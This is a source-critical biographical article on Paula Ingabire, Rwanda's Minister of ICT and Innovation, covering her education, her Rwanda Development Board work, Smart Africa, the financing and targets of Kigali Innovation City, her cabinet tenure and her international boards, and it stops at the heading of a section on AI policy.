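# Paula Ingabire: engineer and Rwanda's Minister of ICT and Innovation

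## Engineering education and early work in government technology

Paula Ingabire is a Rwandan computer engineer who has been her country's Minister of ICT (information and communications technology) and Innovation since October 2018. Before 2018 she was an official who worked on government technology projects and on attracting technology investment to Rwanda. Her ministry, MINICT, develops and coordinates national ICT policy. She was still in office on 21 October 2026, when, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), she told young people at a public meeting with President Paul Kagame to use online platforms to learn job skills.

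Around the turn of the century, Rwanda's government decided to base the country's development on ICT. It committed to four consecutive five-year ICT plans running from 2001 to 2020, according to JICA (2019), Japan's government aid agency. Early in that period, foreign support dried up because of the dot-com bust, and many developing countries had to suspend similar plans. The goal is a knowledge economy, based more on services and skills than on farming. The ICT sector grew by 16% in 2015, against 6.9% for the rest of the economy, according to the *ICT sector profile* for that year, but Zaidan (2026), in *Rwanda's Innovation Ecosystem*, finds the results of the country's many innovation bodies "modest, donor-dependent and unevenly distributed". The Rwanda Development Board (RDB), the government agency that promotes investment, was responsible for some of the practical work. It had a broad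 remit, and its participants at a June 2013 conference included heads of investment promotion, services, IT, and tourism and conservation, along with a head veterinarian, according to the list in the Ministry of Youth and ICT's *Smart Rwanda Days* (2013).

### The official biographies

Most published information about Ingabire's career before 2018 comes from one short official text. According to the version in MINICT's *About The Ministry*, she headed the RDB's ICT Business Development Department, coordinated Kigali Innovation City (a planned technology district in the capital), worked as "Smart Africa coordinator", and took degrees in Kigali and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Broadband Commission's *H.E. Ms. Paula Ingabire* repeats this word for word. Longer versions, all titled *Paula Ingabire*, appear on the sites of the World Economic Forum, the finance and technology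 network GFTN, and Africa Tech Summit. These add e-government and cybersecurity to her RDB work and say she coordinated the creation of Smart Africa, rather than worked as its coordinator. The World Summit Awards (WSA) and World Bank profiles, also titled *Paula Ingabire*, share a different text.

So half a dozen profiles that agree are not independent sources, and the organisations that copy them do not always check what they publish. eLearning Africa's *Hon. Jean de Dieu Rurangirwa*, a speaker page for a June 2026 conference, puts Ingabire's biography under her predecessor's name. Njoya (2025) reported in *Rwanda Names Tech Policy Veteran Yves Iradukunda as New Minister of ICT* that Iradukunda had succeeded her in that September's reshuffle. But MINICT lists Ingabire as minister and Iradukunda, below her, as Minister of State.

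The best first-hand source is Petersen's *How to Close the Digital Gender Gap*, an interview Ingabire gave to ALX, an African technology training company. Petersen's introduction says she became minister at 36, but the birth date usually given for her, 24 January 1983, makes her 35. That error is minor. A bigger problem is that the order in which Ingabire recounts her career does not fit easily with dated documents.

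### Two degrees

Ingabire told Petersen that she had always been comfortable with the sciences and took part in coding programmes in high school. She considered electrical and mechanical engineering before applying for computer science. She earned her bachelor's degree in computer engineering and information technology from the Kigali Institute of Science and Technology, which the government founded in 1997 as its first higher-education institution devoted to technology. Some profiles name the University of Rwanda instead, which is also right in a sense, since a law of September 2013 created the university and made the institute one of its colleges. Ingabire was already working at the RDB by then, so she must have graduated before the change.

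Her master's is from MIT's System Design and Management programme (SDM), which the School of Engineering and the Sloan School of Management run jointly. The programme aims to develop "leaders who can manage complex systems", according to its newsletter, *SDM Pulse* (2017).

A student project in the same newsletter shows what this involves. Chad Jacoby, a US Coast Guard captain with two earlier engineering degrees, had to design a transmission for a hybrid supercar that added an electric motor but was still smaller and lighter. He first thought of improving each component slightly, but mechanical engineers had been doing that for over a century. Drawing on SDM's courses in systems engineering and system architecture, he instead set the familiar design aside, listed the functions the car had to perform (accelerating, charging, starting the engine, braking, shifting gear and reversing), and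 assigned them to as few parts as he could. Electric motors could drive the car backwards and match the speeds of two gears before the gears engaged, so the car didn't need a reverse gear or a friction clutch. Removing them made room for more than 100 pounds of motors and supporting equipment.

The management half of the programme deals with the people who have to use a new system. Bryan Moser, an SDM lecturer, and Shawn Chang, a graduate, looked at why manufacturers struggle to adopt 3D printing. Some of the difficulty is technical, but existing production lines also rely heavily on unwritten know-how, staff may be overzealous or overly cautious about the new method, and a few early failures can turn a whole organisation against it. SDM attracted the Nigerian student in MIT System Design and Management's *Applying systems thinking to challenges in Nigeria* because it does not tie students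 to one industry. Such training would probably help someone who has to move a country's paperwork online, though Ingabire told Petersen only that the programme gave her technical and management knowledge and was "quite useful".

The public record gives neither the years she spent in the programme nor the title of a thesis. She probably wrote one, since the newsletter mentions the thesis research of "SDM fellows". WSA and the World Bank call her a "Fellow at MIT", which sounds like a research appointment, but SDM uses the word for its ordinary degree students, as in the newsletter. The Kigali newspaper The New Times gave the subject of her degree as computer science in *WEF names Minister Ingabire among top young world leaders*, and as engineering and management in a later piece on women engineers. The later version is correct, judging by the degree that Jacoby holds from the same programme.

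### At the Rwanda Development Board

Ingabire told Petersen that she went from university to a job as a junior technology officer at the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), a government agency, where she mostly managed IT projects. She then did her master's, worked at the Rwanda Development Board and on Kigali Innovation City, and became minister.

The 2013 conference list casts doubt on the order of events Ingabire gave an interviewer, in which her master's came before the RDB. She is listed as an RDB employee, so if the master's came first, she had finished it by the middle of that year. She may instead have gone to MIT partway through her time at the RDB and simplified the story. Nothing published settles the matter. The list also has 105 entries for the Rwandan government, many of them IT officials, but none for RISA, the national ICT agency. Its absence from a national ICT conference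 suggests that RISA did not yet exist and that she was using the current name for some earlier body. She said she had worked in the industry for about 12 years before becoming minister, which would mean she started around 2006. Africa Tech Summit credits her with ten years of leading ICT programmes specifically, so the two figures can both be true.

Her rank is clearer for the later years than for the earlier ones. In June 2013 she appears without a title, while Patrick Nyirishema appears as head of the RDB's IT department. By October 2015 she was the agency's head of ICT investment, according to Disrupt Africa's *Transform Africa Summit takes place in Kigali* (2015). This is consistent with the title MINICT later gave for her, head of ICT Business Development. The World Economic Forum describes her as head of information technology and GFTN as head of the "Technology portfolio", either of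 which would be a broader job. Her recorded comments from the time concern investment. In 2015 she told reporters that more than US$150 million had gone into ICT projects in Rwanda in two years, but this national figure does not show how much her department brought in.

The longer biographies list the e-government programme first. Its main project in those years was Irembo, a website where citizens apply for public services. In April 2014 the state contracted a private company, Rwanda Online Platform, to run the site for 25 years and then hand it over. HumanIPO's *Government services in Rwanda to go digital* lists some of the ten services due in the first year, including applications for identity cards and birth certificates and registration for the driving theory test. This was ambitious for a country where about 9% of people used the internet in 2013. The government scheduled the official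 launch for the Transform Africa summit in October 2015, according to MINICT's *Rwanda hosts Transform Africa Summit 2015*. By May 2026 the site offered more than 200 services, according to Brainstorm's *The gateway to Rwanda* (2026).

Irembo was a real and lasting product, but Ingabire's part in it is much less clear. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, she led the implementation of national e-government programmes from the RDB. This is plausible, since the agency's ICT staff in 2013 included managers for IT planning and coordination, ICT advice and rural ICT. But a private company operated Irembo, and Rosemary Mbabazi, the permanent secretary of the Ministry of Youth and ICT, spoke for it in HumanIPO's report. No source shows which decisions were Ingabire's. There is even less evidence about her work in cybersecurity, because the biographies mention the field but name no project,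 law or system.

Her work with JICA has somewhat better support, because JICA itself attests to it. The agency had an adviser on ICT training in Rwanda in 2010–2011 and one on national ICT policy in 2011–2012 (Asanuma, 2020, *Cooperation in Rwanda's ICT Sector*). One of its experts, Atsushi Yamanaka, helped with the country's ICT strategy and insisted that Rwandans lead the drafting. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he did so because of Rwanda's experience in 2000, when it accepted many proposals from aid organisations and companies but had trouble carrying them out, as they took too little account of what Rwandans wanted. The government, the ICT chamber of Rwanda's business federation and JICA also set up kLab, a Kigali workspace for technology start-ups. It opened in May 2012 with 20 members and had over 400 by October 2015, when Disrupt Africa reported that 30 start-ups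 were using it every day.

JICA's *The Youth Behind Rwanda's ICT Sector*, from July 2019, notes that Ingabire had worked with Yamanaka since her time at the RDB, and includes her statement thanking Japan for its part in kLab. She says the partnership began ten years earlier, while MINICT dates JICA's support from 2010. This is good evidence of a long working relationship, but it does not show that she was a founder of kLab, and she did not claim to be one.

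### What "coordinated the creation of Smart Africa" can mean

Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that coordinates policy on broadband and digital services, grew out of the Transform Africa summit. Rwanda and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, held the summit in Kigali on 28–31 October 2013. Brookings' *Why Smart Africa is smart policy* credits the idea for it to Kagame and Hamadoun Touré, then head of the ITU. The summit produced the Smart Africa Manifesto, a commitment to put ICT at the centre of national development. More than 2,000 participants and seven heads of state and government attended, according to a report by staff of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. The report does not mention Ingabire.

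It took more than two years to turn the manifesto into an organisation. The African Union endorsed it in January 2014, according to the preamble of the Smart Africa agreement. The board of heads of state first met that June in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea (Paul Kagame's website, 2014). By September the board had picked eight priorities and assigned each to a country, with smart cities going to Rwanda and the digital economy to Kenya (Paul Kagame's website, 2014). Touré became founding executive director in October 2015 and took office in January 2016, according to the Internet Society. On 31 January 2016 he and Rwanda's foreign minister, Louise Mushikiwabo, signed the agreement that fixed the headquarters in Kigali. Paul Kagame's website (2016) describes the signing as sealing the creation of the secretariat.

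For about 27 months, Smart Africa had a manifesto and a board of presidents but no permanent office. Somebody in Kigali had to prepare the meetings, keep the member governments in touch and get the secretariat started. The title "Smart Africa coordinator" in Ingabire's biographies probably refers to this work, which would naturally have gone to a Rwandan civil servant. This is an inference, because the claim rests on official profiles written after she became minister, and none of them gives dates or tasks. The evidence does rule out that she conceived the alliance or ran it.

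The evidence for the years before 2018 does not fully support WSA's statement that she was "at the helm of Transform Africa". Jean Philbert Nsengimana, the ICT minister at the time, told Aina in *African digital transformation not yet rapid* that his ministry had organised the early summits and that the secretariat took over with the 2017 summit. He also said that membership had grown from seven countries in 2015 to twenty. By November 2025 the board included 42 heads of state, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

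Ingabire's published account of Smart Africa's founding is short and slightly inaccurate. She told Benamara (2023), in the interview *Harmonized Regulations and Policies Key to Innovation and Growth in Africa*, that the alliance had begun ten years earlier with a host country agreement. The interview took place a week after Rwanda's parliament ratified the Smart Africa agreement. Only the manifesto existed ten years earlier, and Mushikiwabo and Touré signed the host agreement in 2016.

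## Kigali Innovation City

The last project Ingabire ran before she became minister was Kigali Innovation City (KIC), a planned property development of about 61 hectares in the capital's Special Economic Zone, where companies get exemptions from import duties and value-added tax. The plan puts universities, offices, start-up incubators, housing, shops and a hotel on one site, so that each supplies something the others need. Large companies hire some of the engineers the universities train, and others start their own firms in the incubators, near possible customers and partners. Successful firms then make the district more attractive to other companies and universities.

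### The search for an investor

Rwanda was looking for an investor by May 2016. In a presentation a year later, the Rwanda Development Board (2017) invited investors to set up an innovation lab, for example in financial technology or biomedical engineering, or to construct some of the main buildings, including a skills academy and a centre for technology companies. The main selling point was a supply of graduates from Carnegie Mellon University, an American institution, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), with the African Leadership University to follow.

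Ingabire's job at the RDB was to find technology investors, but the presentation does not mention her. The Broadband Commission calls her the project's coordinator and WSA calls her its head, but neither gives dates or describes a decision she made. The government signed the first big deal on 7 November 2018, about three weeks after her appointment as minister. Negotiations of this kind usually take months, so she had probably worked on it as coordinator.

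By 2020 KIC had a managing director, Tesi Rusagara, who spoke for it in the investment magazine fDi Intelligence. As minister, Ingabire explained the project and promoted it to investors, while other officials signed the contracts.

### From the first deal to the groundbreaking

The partner in the 2018 deal was Africa50, an infrastructure investor founded by the African Development Bank and a group of African states. It agreed to develop and finance the "Digital Innovation Precinct", the commercial part of the district, and became co-sponsor of the project (Africa50, 2018). In MINICT's *How the Africa50 deal will shape Rwanda's tech hub*, Ingabire said that Africa50 would join early, help draw up a master plan, work out how much money the project needed and look for others to provide it. Africa50 would also take a stake, though nobody disclosed its size.

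The African Development Bank nevertheless listed the deal as a "US$400 million Cooperation Agreement". The Rwanda Development Board (2019) later described the document as a term sheet, which normally outlines the conditions for a future contract, so the agreement may not have committed anyone to spending US$400 million.

That contract, a joint development agreement, followed in August 2019. The RDB and Africa50 agreed to set up a joint company to develop, finance, build and run the commercial parts of KIC. The government agreed to provide the land, pay for roads, lighting and power, and arrange tax incentives. Clare Akamanzi, the RDB's chief executive, signed for the government, and Ingabire gave a statement of support.

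The next formal step came more than two years later, on 17 December 2021, when the partners presented the master plan and signed a shareholders' agreement, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *The Republic of Rwanda, Africa50 Unveil the Kigali Innovation City Urban Masterplan* (2021). Construction was to begin in 2022 with roads, drains, street lighting, walkways, a first mixed-use building and a visitor centre. Yves Iradukunda, then permanent secretary of MINICT, represented Ingabire at the ceremony. A week later the Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa (BADEA), which is owned by 18 Arab states, agreed to lend Rwanda US$20 million for the basic infrastructure.

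Ingabire then helped to look for more money. In February 2022 she met Africa50's chief executive, Alain Ebobissé, in Dubai to discuss the project, according to Africa50 (2022). The following month they and Akamanzi presented it to investors online. Africa50's *Africa Investment Forum* (2022) describes the session as covering the project's social and economic impact, investment opportunities and recent milestones.

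Construction officially began two years later than the master plan had foreseen. On 31 May 2024, in Nairobi, the government, the RDB and Africa50 signed an implementation agreement covering exclusive rights to develop, operate and commercialise the district. The finance minister, Uzziel Ndagijimana, signed for the government and Ingabire witnessed the signing, as Oluka (2024) reported in *Kigali Innovation City Project Receives Major Boost*. Prime Minister Édouard Ngirente led the groundbreaking on 10 September 2024, nearly six years after the first deal. At the ceremony, Ingabire called for products made at KIC to be sold around the world, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *The Government of Rwanda, Africa50 and BADEA break ground on the construction* (2024).

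### Who owns, builds and lends

KIC is officially a public-private partnership, but its known sponsors and lender all belong to governments or public institutions. The RDB is a state agency. Africa50's shareholders at the time of the groundbreaking were 32 African countries (including Rwanda), the African Development Bank and two central banks. Africa50 invests for profit, so it has reason to care whether the offices find tenants, but it is not the private capital the project is supposed to attract.

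The shareholders, the RDB and Africa50, agreed to split the cost of early development equally, according to Rwanda's Ministry of Finance and Economic Planning's *Kigali Innovation City Project secures US$ 20 million to finance basic infrastructure* (2021). Kigali Innovation City Company Ltd, which Craig Clulow headed at the time of the groundbreaking, oversees the works. BADEA's loan agreement is with the government, which needs the money to deliver the roads, electricity, water and digital networks it promised its partner. BADEA owns no part of the project, and the government has to repay the loan even if few companies come.

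The loan would cover about a fifteenth of the estimated US$300 million cost. Africa50's project page, *Kigali Innovation City*, mentions a further "strategic sponsor (to be selected)" and says other investors could join later. Ngirente said in 2018 that the project needed more private investors to succeed fully, and at the groundbreaking he was still urging local and foreign investors to join, according to *Prime Minister officiated the groundbreaking ceremony of the Kigali Innovation City (KIC)* (Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister, 2024).

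### The promised figures

The US$300 million is an estimate of the project's cost, close to the US$315 million that Ingabire gave in 2018 for the real estate alone. Other published estimates differ widely. The New Times puts the cost at US$420 million for 11 components, and fDi Intelligence gives the same total. ComesaRIA's *Kigali Innovation City*, an entry on a regional investment map, gives only US$100 million. Some of these estimates may leave out the infrastructure or the university campuses, but none is broken down in enough detail to tell.

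The larger figure of US$2 billion is a projected value on completion, taken from financial modelling that the consultancy McKinsey did for Rwanda. It is more than six times the expected cost. The published statements do not explain whether it refers to the buildings, the companies in them or a wider benefit to the economy. MINICT's *Innovation & Emerging Technologies Directorate General* uses only the phrase "$2 billion Kigali Innovation City project", so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the budget.

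KIC is also supposed to bring in US$150 million a year in ICT exports and, apparently in total, more than US$300 million in foreign direct investment. The investment target is about as large as the cost of the district, so it may include foreign money spent on construction. In its 2017 presentation, the RDB gave US$150 million as a goal for the whole country by 2020, to come from outsourced business services and the creative industries. A year later, the same amount appeared as the expected yearly exports of KIC alone. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask how the export target was calculated.

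The sources differ most on when the 50,000 jobs will arrive. The RDB said in 2019 and 2021 that the project would create them over its life, while Africa50 says on its page that they will come "upon its completion". ITWeb Africa's *Rwanda breaks ground on $300m Kigali Innovation City* puts both the jobs and the exports within two years of the groundbreaking, by September 2026. The two-year deadline is almost certainly a mistake, since ComesaRIA gives eight to ten years for developing the facilities alone.

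The difference matters because 50,000 people working on 61 hectares at the same time would mean about 820 per hectare, on a site that also has to fit campuses, housing and green space. The target is easier to believe if it includes construction and other temporary jobs over decades, or jobs elsewhere that depend on the district. But it would then be a much weaker guide to how many people will work there on an ordinary day.

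The last target is 2,600 graduates a year for 30 years, or 78,000 in all. It includes everyone who graduates from a university in KIC. Some of them would have graduated anyway, because Carnegie Mellon, AIMS and the African Leadership University were operating in Rwanda before Africa50 joined the project.

These targets have hardly changed since 2018, although the site has shrunk from 70 hectares to 61 and the start of construction was delayed. The figures seem to have been copied from one press release to the next rather than updated as the plans changed.

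### What exists on the site

According to allAfrica, three academic institutions were already in place when construction officially began in September 2024: Carnegie Mellon University Africa, the African Leadership University and the University of Rwanda's regional centre for biomedical engineering and e-health. Carnegie Mellon's campus had opened in 2019, and the biomedical centre was still under construction at the end of 2021. Most of the academic part of KIC therefore came before the BADEA loan and the master plan.

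Kigali Innovation City is still smaller than the government has suggested. MINICT's directorate page advertises seven "world-class universities", while the RDB's 2019 plan has four. AIMS would be the fourth, but its place on the site has been uncertain for years. In 2018 it had secured investment to start building there. By December 2021 the finance ministry described it as only "considering" the move, but the announcement of the 2024 implementation agreement again counted it among KIC's institutions.

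There are fewer companies. Cooper Pharma, a drug maker, was operating in KIC by the end of 2021. Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, opened its first African office there and has hired graduates of Carnegie Mellon's Kigali campus. Ansys is the best available example of the district working as intended, by drawing a foreign company to where the engineers are. But it is only one company, and this account comes from its manager's remarks at the groundbreaking, where speakers had little reason to discuss difficulties.

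The state of the commercial district in 2026 is harder to establish. The engineering consultancy SMEC was appointed to check the quality of the first two phases of infrastructure and improve the contractor's performance over 18 months, according to its *Kigali Innovation City Engineer of Record Advisor*. SMEC had earlier worked on the master plan with its sister company Surbana Jurong. If the 18 months began around the groundbreaking, they ended in about March 2026. By early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the infrastructure was complete or that the planned first building and visitor centre had opened, though work may well have progressed without an announcement. The public evidence shows only a working university cluster with a few companies, next to a commercial district that was under construction when last reported.

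### The case for building first

Ingabire defends this order of events by saying that Rwanda deliberately started with the universities. She told reporters at the time of the groundbreaking that people were "the right fuel" for innovation, and that a country could put up amazing buildings and still wait a long time for results if it lacked people to work in them. This makes sense for a small economy that cannot count on technology companies arriving by themselves, and the Ansys office gives it some support. It may also be a flattering description of what happened, since the universities came first partly because the rest of the project was late. The RDB was already offering investors the chance to put up office buildings in 2017, and the master plan scheduled the first mixed-use building for 2022.

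The government also argues that paying for roads and power before tenants arrive lowers the risk for later investors. A private developer would have to charge the cost of roads and drains to the first few buildings, which could make them unprofitable. If the state pays, later investors can connect to what is already there. The Rwanda Development Board made this case when it presented the master plan, expecting the first roads, drains and buildings to help attract more investment. But this moves the risk to the Rwandan state, which will have borrowed for infrastructure that is worth little without tenants.

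In a rapid evidence review published in May 2026 in the Institute of Development Studies' K4DD series, Zaidan examines whether this approach has worked for Rwanda as a whole. Zaidan describes an innovation system that the state built from the top down after the civil war, with many new institutions and flagship projects such as KIC. The economy has grown by more than 6% a year, yet Zaidan finds the system's results modest and dependent on donors. KIC is still under construction, so it could hardly have changed those results much. But the finding is a reason not to assume that companies and inventions will follow once the institutions and buildings are in place.

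Funding for the innovators themselves is scarce. The National Research and Innovation Fund, one of two government-backed funds for new ideas, received 1.23 billion Rwandan francs (about US$920,000) in the 2025/26 budget, according to KT Press. In 2022, USTDA, the US government's trade and development agency, offered the RDB almost as much, US$800,000, for a single feasibility study of smart-city technology at KIC by an American firm.

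## Minister since 2018, and her international roles

President Paul Kagame appointed Ingabire to the cabinet on 18 October 2018, in a reshuffle that cut its membership from 31 to 26 and gave half the posts to women. Tabaro's *Rwanda Gets New 50-50 Gender Cabinet, Fewer Ministers* described her as an "IT specialist" replacing Jean de Dieu Rurangirwa. The EastAfrican's *Out goes the Old Guard* counted her among the "youthful newcomers" and reported that Kagame had earlier hinted that the ruling party would retire some of its old cadres and promote younger people. She was 35, and The New Times put the new cabinet's average age at 47.5.

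Rurangirwa handed over to Ingabire on 22 October. At the same ceremony, Claudette Irere took over as permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Minister Paula Ingabire takes over as the Minister of ICT and Innovation* (2018). Ingabire praised the "very capable team" her predecessor had left her and asked the staff for their support.

### How ministers are chosen, and what this one is responsible for

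Under Rwanda's current constitution (Official Gazette, 2023), the president appoints ministers after consulting the prime minister, whom he also appoints and can dismiss. The prime minister sets each minister's duties, following the president's guidelines. The president chairs cabinet meetings whenever he attends, and the cabinet answers to both him and parliament.

The president has to form a new cabinet after each presidential election and whenever he appoints a new prime minister, allAfrica explained in July 2025. So he has to reappoint even the ministers he wants to keep.

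*Prime Minister's Order No 083/03 of 14/08/2020* (Official Gazette, 2020) sets out 11 legal responsibilities for Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT). The ministry drafts policies, strategies and laws on ICT and innovation, develops projects, advises other ministries and checks whether national policies are working. It also raises money for the sector and looks for partners and investors. According to the ministry's *Latest updates*, it supervises affiliated agencies, which carry out its policies and programmes.

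Ingabire has less power to decide alone than her title suggests. Her staff can write a bill, but the cabinet has to introduce it and parliament has to pass it. Even her ministry's structure and salaries are set by a prime minister's order, which the labour minister proposed and the cabinet approved. When an announcement credits her with a law or a programme, she was most likely responsible for preparing and supervising it, while others usually made the final decision and handled the daily running.

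### Eight years in the same post

Kagame won the presidential election of July 2024 with 99% of the vote. He kept Ingabire and most of her colleagues in the cabinet he announced that August, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Paula Ingabire Retains Her Position as Rwanda’s Minister of ICT and Innovation*. In July 2025 he appointed a new prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, and so had to form another cabinet, which had four new members, none at the ICT ministry.

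On 18 September 2025, Yves Iradukunda, the permanent secretary since 2020, became the ministry's first minister of state, a rank below minister, allAfrica reported. Njoya mistook this appointment for Ingabire's removal. Eraste Rurangwa, who came from the National Cyber Security Authority, replaced Iradukunda as permanent secretary. The promotion probably gave Ingabire a political deputy to share her work, including some of the diplomacy. A photograph in *TechHub Chronicles September* (2025), published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, shows Iradukunda with the head of the ITU, the UN telecoms agency, while Rwanda was presenting its candidacy there.

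According to allAfrica, Kagame replaced the ministers of infrastructure, labour and trade on 10 June 2026. Ingabire kept her post, and the CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2026) still listed her as ICT minister on 23 June. RNA News' *Uwacu Julienne a été nommée Ministre de la Fonction Publique* (2026) reports the latest change, Julienne Uwacu's appointment as labour minister in late October. She is the third person to hold that job since the beginning of June. Uwacu had been sports minister until October 2018, when she lost her post in the reshuffle that brought Ingabire into the cabinet.

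Of the eight people Tabaro names as taking over ministries in the 2018 reshuffle, only Ingabire is still in the same job, according to the CIA list of June 2026. The only other one on the list is Albert Murasira, who has moved from defence to emergency management.

Kagame said on 17 June 2026 that officials often lose their posts because they repeatedly fail to deliver. According to allAfrica, he described agreeing a plan with an official, approving everything it needed, and finding six months later that the person "does not even know where the process stands". By that reasoning, Ingabire's eight years in one post suggest that he is satisfied with her. His opinion is some evidence of her performance, since he sees more of her work than outsiders do. But it is one man's judgement, and ministers can also keep their posts because the president trusts them politically or has nobody better in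 mind.

### Work outside AI

Results from Ingabire's time as minister are harder to find than launches. The best starting point is the figures that Prime Minister Édouard Ngirente gave parliament in December 2019. He said Rwanda had created 123,670 ICT-related jobs since 2000, according to *PM Ngirente highlights ICT role in Rwanda’s knowledge-based economy* (2019), published by Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister. Of these jobs, 107,858 were in ICT companies and the app industry, and about 4,000 were for agents of Irembo, the public services website. Ingabire had been minister for only about 14 months of that period, so the total is a baseline for her term and provides very little evidence about her performance. A later count on the same basis would be much more useful for assessing it.

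In 2019, Ingabire advocated blockchain, a way of keeping records on many computers at once so that they are hard to alter. She saw it as one of a group of new technologies that could help Rwanda develop its health care and tourism, according to PC Tech Magazine, citing The New Times. Blockchain could plausibly help hospitals, insurers and patients, who all need records they can trust, but an ordinary database run by one competent agency can often do the same job more cheaply. Most of the benefit also depends on how good the records are in the first place. In 2024 the magazine still described her as an advocate of blockchain, but it named no health or tourism service that had resulted.

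In March 2026 the government launched Innovate Rwanda, a website for start-ups and the organisations that deal with them. Founders create profiles and look for funding, partners and support programmes. Incubators and other support bodies advertise those programmes and track which start-ups take part. Investors can browse verified profiles and contact organisations that help with background checks on companies.

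Innovate Rwanda is meant to reduce fragmentation, according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's launch announcement, *Government of Rwanda launches Innovate Rwanda to strengthen the national innovation ecosystem*. This is a sensible aim in a country with many small programmes, where a founder may not know which to approach. But a directory can't increase the money investors have, and it becomes outdated if start-ups stop updating their profiles. The announcement gives no target for users or investment, describes the benefits in general terms, and doesn't mention Ingabire. The platform is part of her record because it falls within her ministry's remit, but there is no evidence that she designed it.

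The ministry also has a National Data Sharing Policy, meant to help government institutions exchange information. This could matter more to ordinary people than a start-up website, since citizens often have to carry documents between offices because the offices don't share records. Iradukunda wrote in the ministry's *TechHub Chronicles April* (2025) that the policy was making public services "more efficient, responsive, and citizen-centered". That is the ministry's opinion of its own policy, and shorter waiting times or fewer repeated forms would be better evidence.

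At the public meeting with Kagame in October 2026, which drew 10,000 people, Ingabire said that digital tools could raise productivity in farming and tailoring, according to allAfrica. She also warned the audience against comparing themselves with people who show off on social media.

### The World Economic Forum

Ingabire's most prominent international post is her seat on the Board of Trustees of the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation known for its annual meeting in Davos. She joined on 2 September 2020, together with Thomas Buberl, the head of the insurer AXA. The board is the Forum's highest governing body and is responsible for its strategy (World Economic Forum, 2020). A separate Managing Board runs the organisation (World Economic Forum, *Our leadership and governance*).

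The trustees' main power is choosing the Forum's leaders. When its founder, Klaus Schwab, resigned as chairman in April 2025, they held an extraordinary meeting, unanimously appointed an interim chairman and set up a committee to find a permanent one, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). They also took charge of the search for a new president after Børge Brende decided to step down in February 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026).

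As one of 28 trustees, including the two co-chairs, Ingabire has a say in such decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, confirms that she is still on the board. She probably has less influence on the details than some other trustees. In 2020 she sat on neither the Governing Board nor the Audit and Risk Committee, two smaller groups of trustees, and the 2026 list has no committee mark next to her name.

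Ingabire's seat on the World Economic Forum's board does not formally come with her office. Trustees can stay on when they change jobs. Tharman Shanmugaratnam was listed as a senior minister of Singapore in 2020 and as its president in 2026, and the physicist Fabiola Gianotti remained a trustee after leaving the top job at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Trustees are not supposed to represent "any personal or professional interests", according to the Forum's *Leadership and Governance*. But being a minister must have helped her. Schwab said her nomination was meant to highlight the Forum's strong relationship with Africa, particularly Rwanda. She is now the only serving government minister on the board.

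The World Economic Forum also lists Ingabire as a member of its cybersecurity board and of the advisory board for its Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a global network with a centre in Kigali. An advisory board like this can suggest what the centres should work on, but it has no authority over the governments that host them. The cybersecurity board probably has a similar role.

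She was also a founding board member of the EDISON Alliance, a network that aimed to connect a billion people to essential services by 2025. Iradukunda was a deputy on the same board while he was her permanent secretary, according to eLearning Africa's *Yves Iradukunda*. This suggests that the seat belonged at least partly to the ministry.

### Other boards

The Broadband Commission lists Ingabire among its members under her ministerial title. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set up the commission in 2010 to persuade governments and companies to extend fast internet access. It publishes reports and proposes nonbinding targets. Kagame has long been one of its co-chairs, so Rwanda's influence there does not depend on its ICT minister.

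Judging by her Forum biography, she also still sits on the International Advisory Board of the Global Finance and Technology Network (GFTN). GFTN brings together financial technology companies, investors and regulators, and its advisers have no regulatory power. The role suits her aim of bringing foreign technology firms to Kigali. She has also belonged to a high-level group on relations between Africa and Europe, a discussion forum without formal powers, but it is unclear whether she still does.

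According to the Forum, Ingabire used to serve on the board of the World Summit Awards, an international competition for digital projects. GFTN's *Hon. Paula Ingabire* still lists this as a current role, but the Forum's version is newer, since it includes an honour from 2025.

### Honours

The Forum admitted Ingabire to its Young Global Leaders community in March 2020, about 17 months after she became minister. It selects the members itself, all of them under 40 when they join, for a programme lasting several years, which she has since completed. Her selection shows that the Forum saw promise in her, but it should not count as a separate endorsement from her trusteeship, because the Forum gave her both within six months and Schwab named her membership of the community as one reason for the trusteeship.

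Apolitical, an online learning network for public servants, has put her on two lists, the first of influential people in digital government. GFTN says she was in the top 20 of a list of 100 in 2019, while the World Economic Forum dates the honour to 2020 and mentions only 20 people. They are almost certainly describing the same honour, and GFTN's version is more likely to be right because it is more exact. If so, she had been minister for roughly a year at most, too short a time for most national programmes to show results, so Apolitical was probably recognising her position, her earlier work or her plans.

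In November 2020 the Africa Youth Awards named her one of the year's most influential young Africans. Such influence is hard to separate from the job, since any minister who speaks at many conferences will be better known than the engineers and officials who build the services.

Apolitical's second list, from 2025, named 100 leading public servants on AI adoption. Ingabire's place on it is somewhat better evidence that people in the field associate her with actual work, because the list is narrower than the first and came after she had been in office for nearly seven years. It does not show how many Rwandans use an AI service or whether the service is good.

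## How artificial intelligence became part of her work

Ingabire's ministry first dealt with AI as one of several new technologies that needed rules. In 2020 the ministry and the World Economic Forum opened the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) in Kigali. The centre works on policy for emerging technologies in general and was the first African member of the Forum's network.

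C4IR Rwanda was "instrumental" in developing the country's 2021 data protection and privacy law, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy*. The centre belongs to the Forum's network, so the Forum has some interest in saying so. The law matters for AI because many useful applications need personal data. The Forum's example is a chatbot that identifies patients who need urgent care. It has to handle people's symptoms, and a hospital may hesitate to use it without clear rules on who can see that information. Ingabire was the minister in charge, but no source records what she contributed to the text of the law.

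### The National AI Policy

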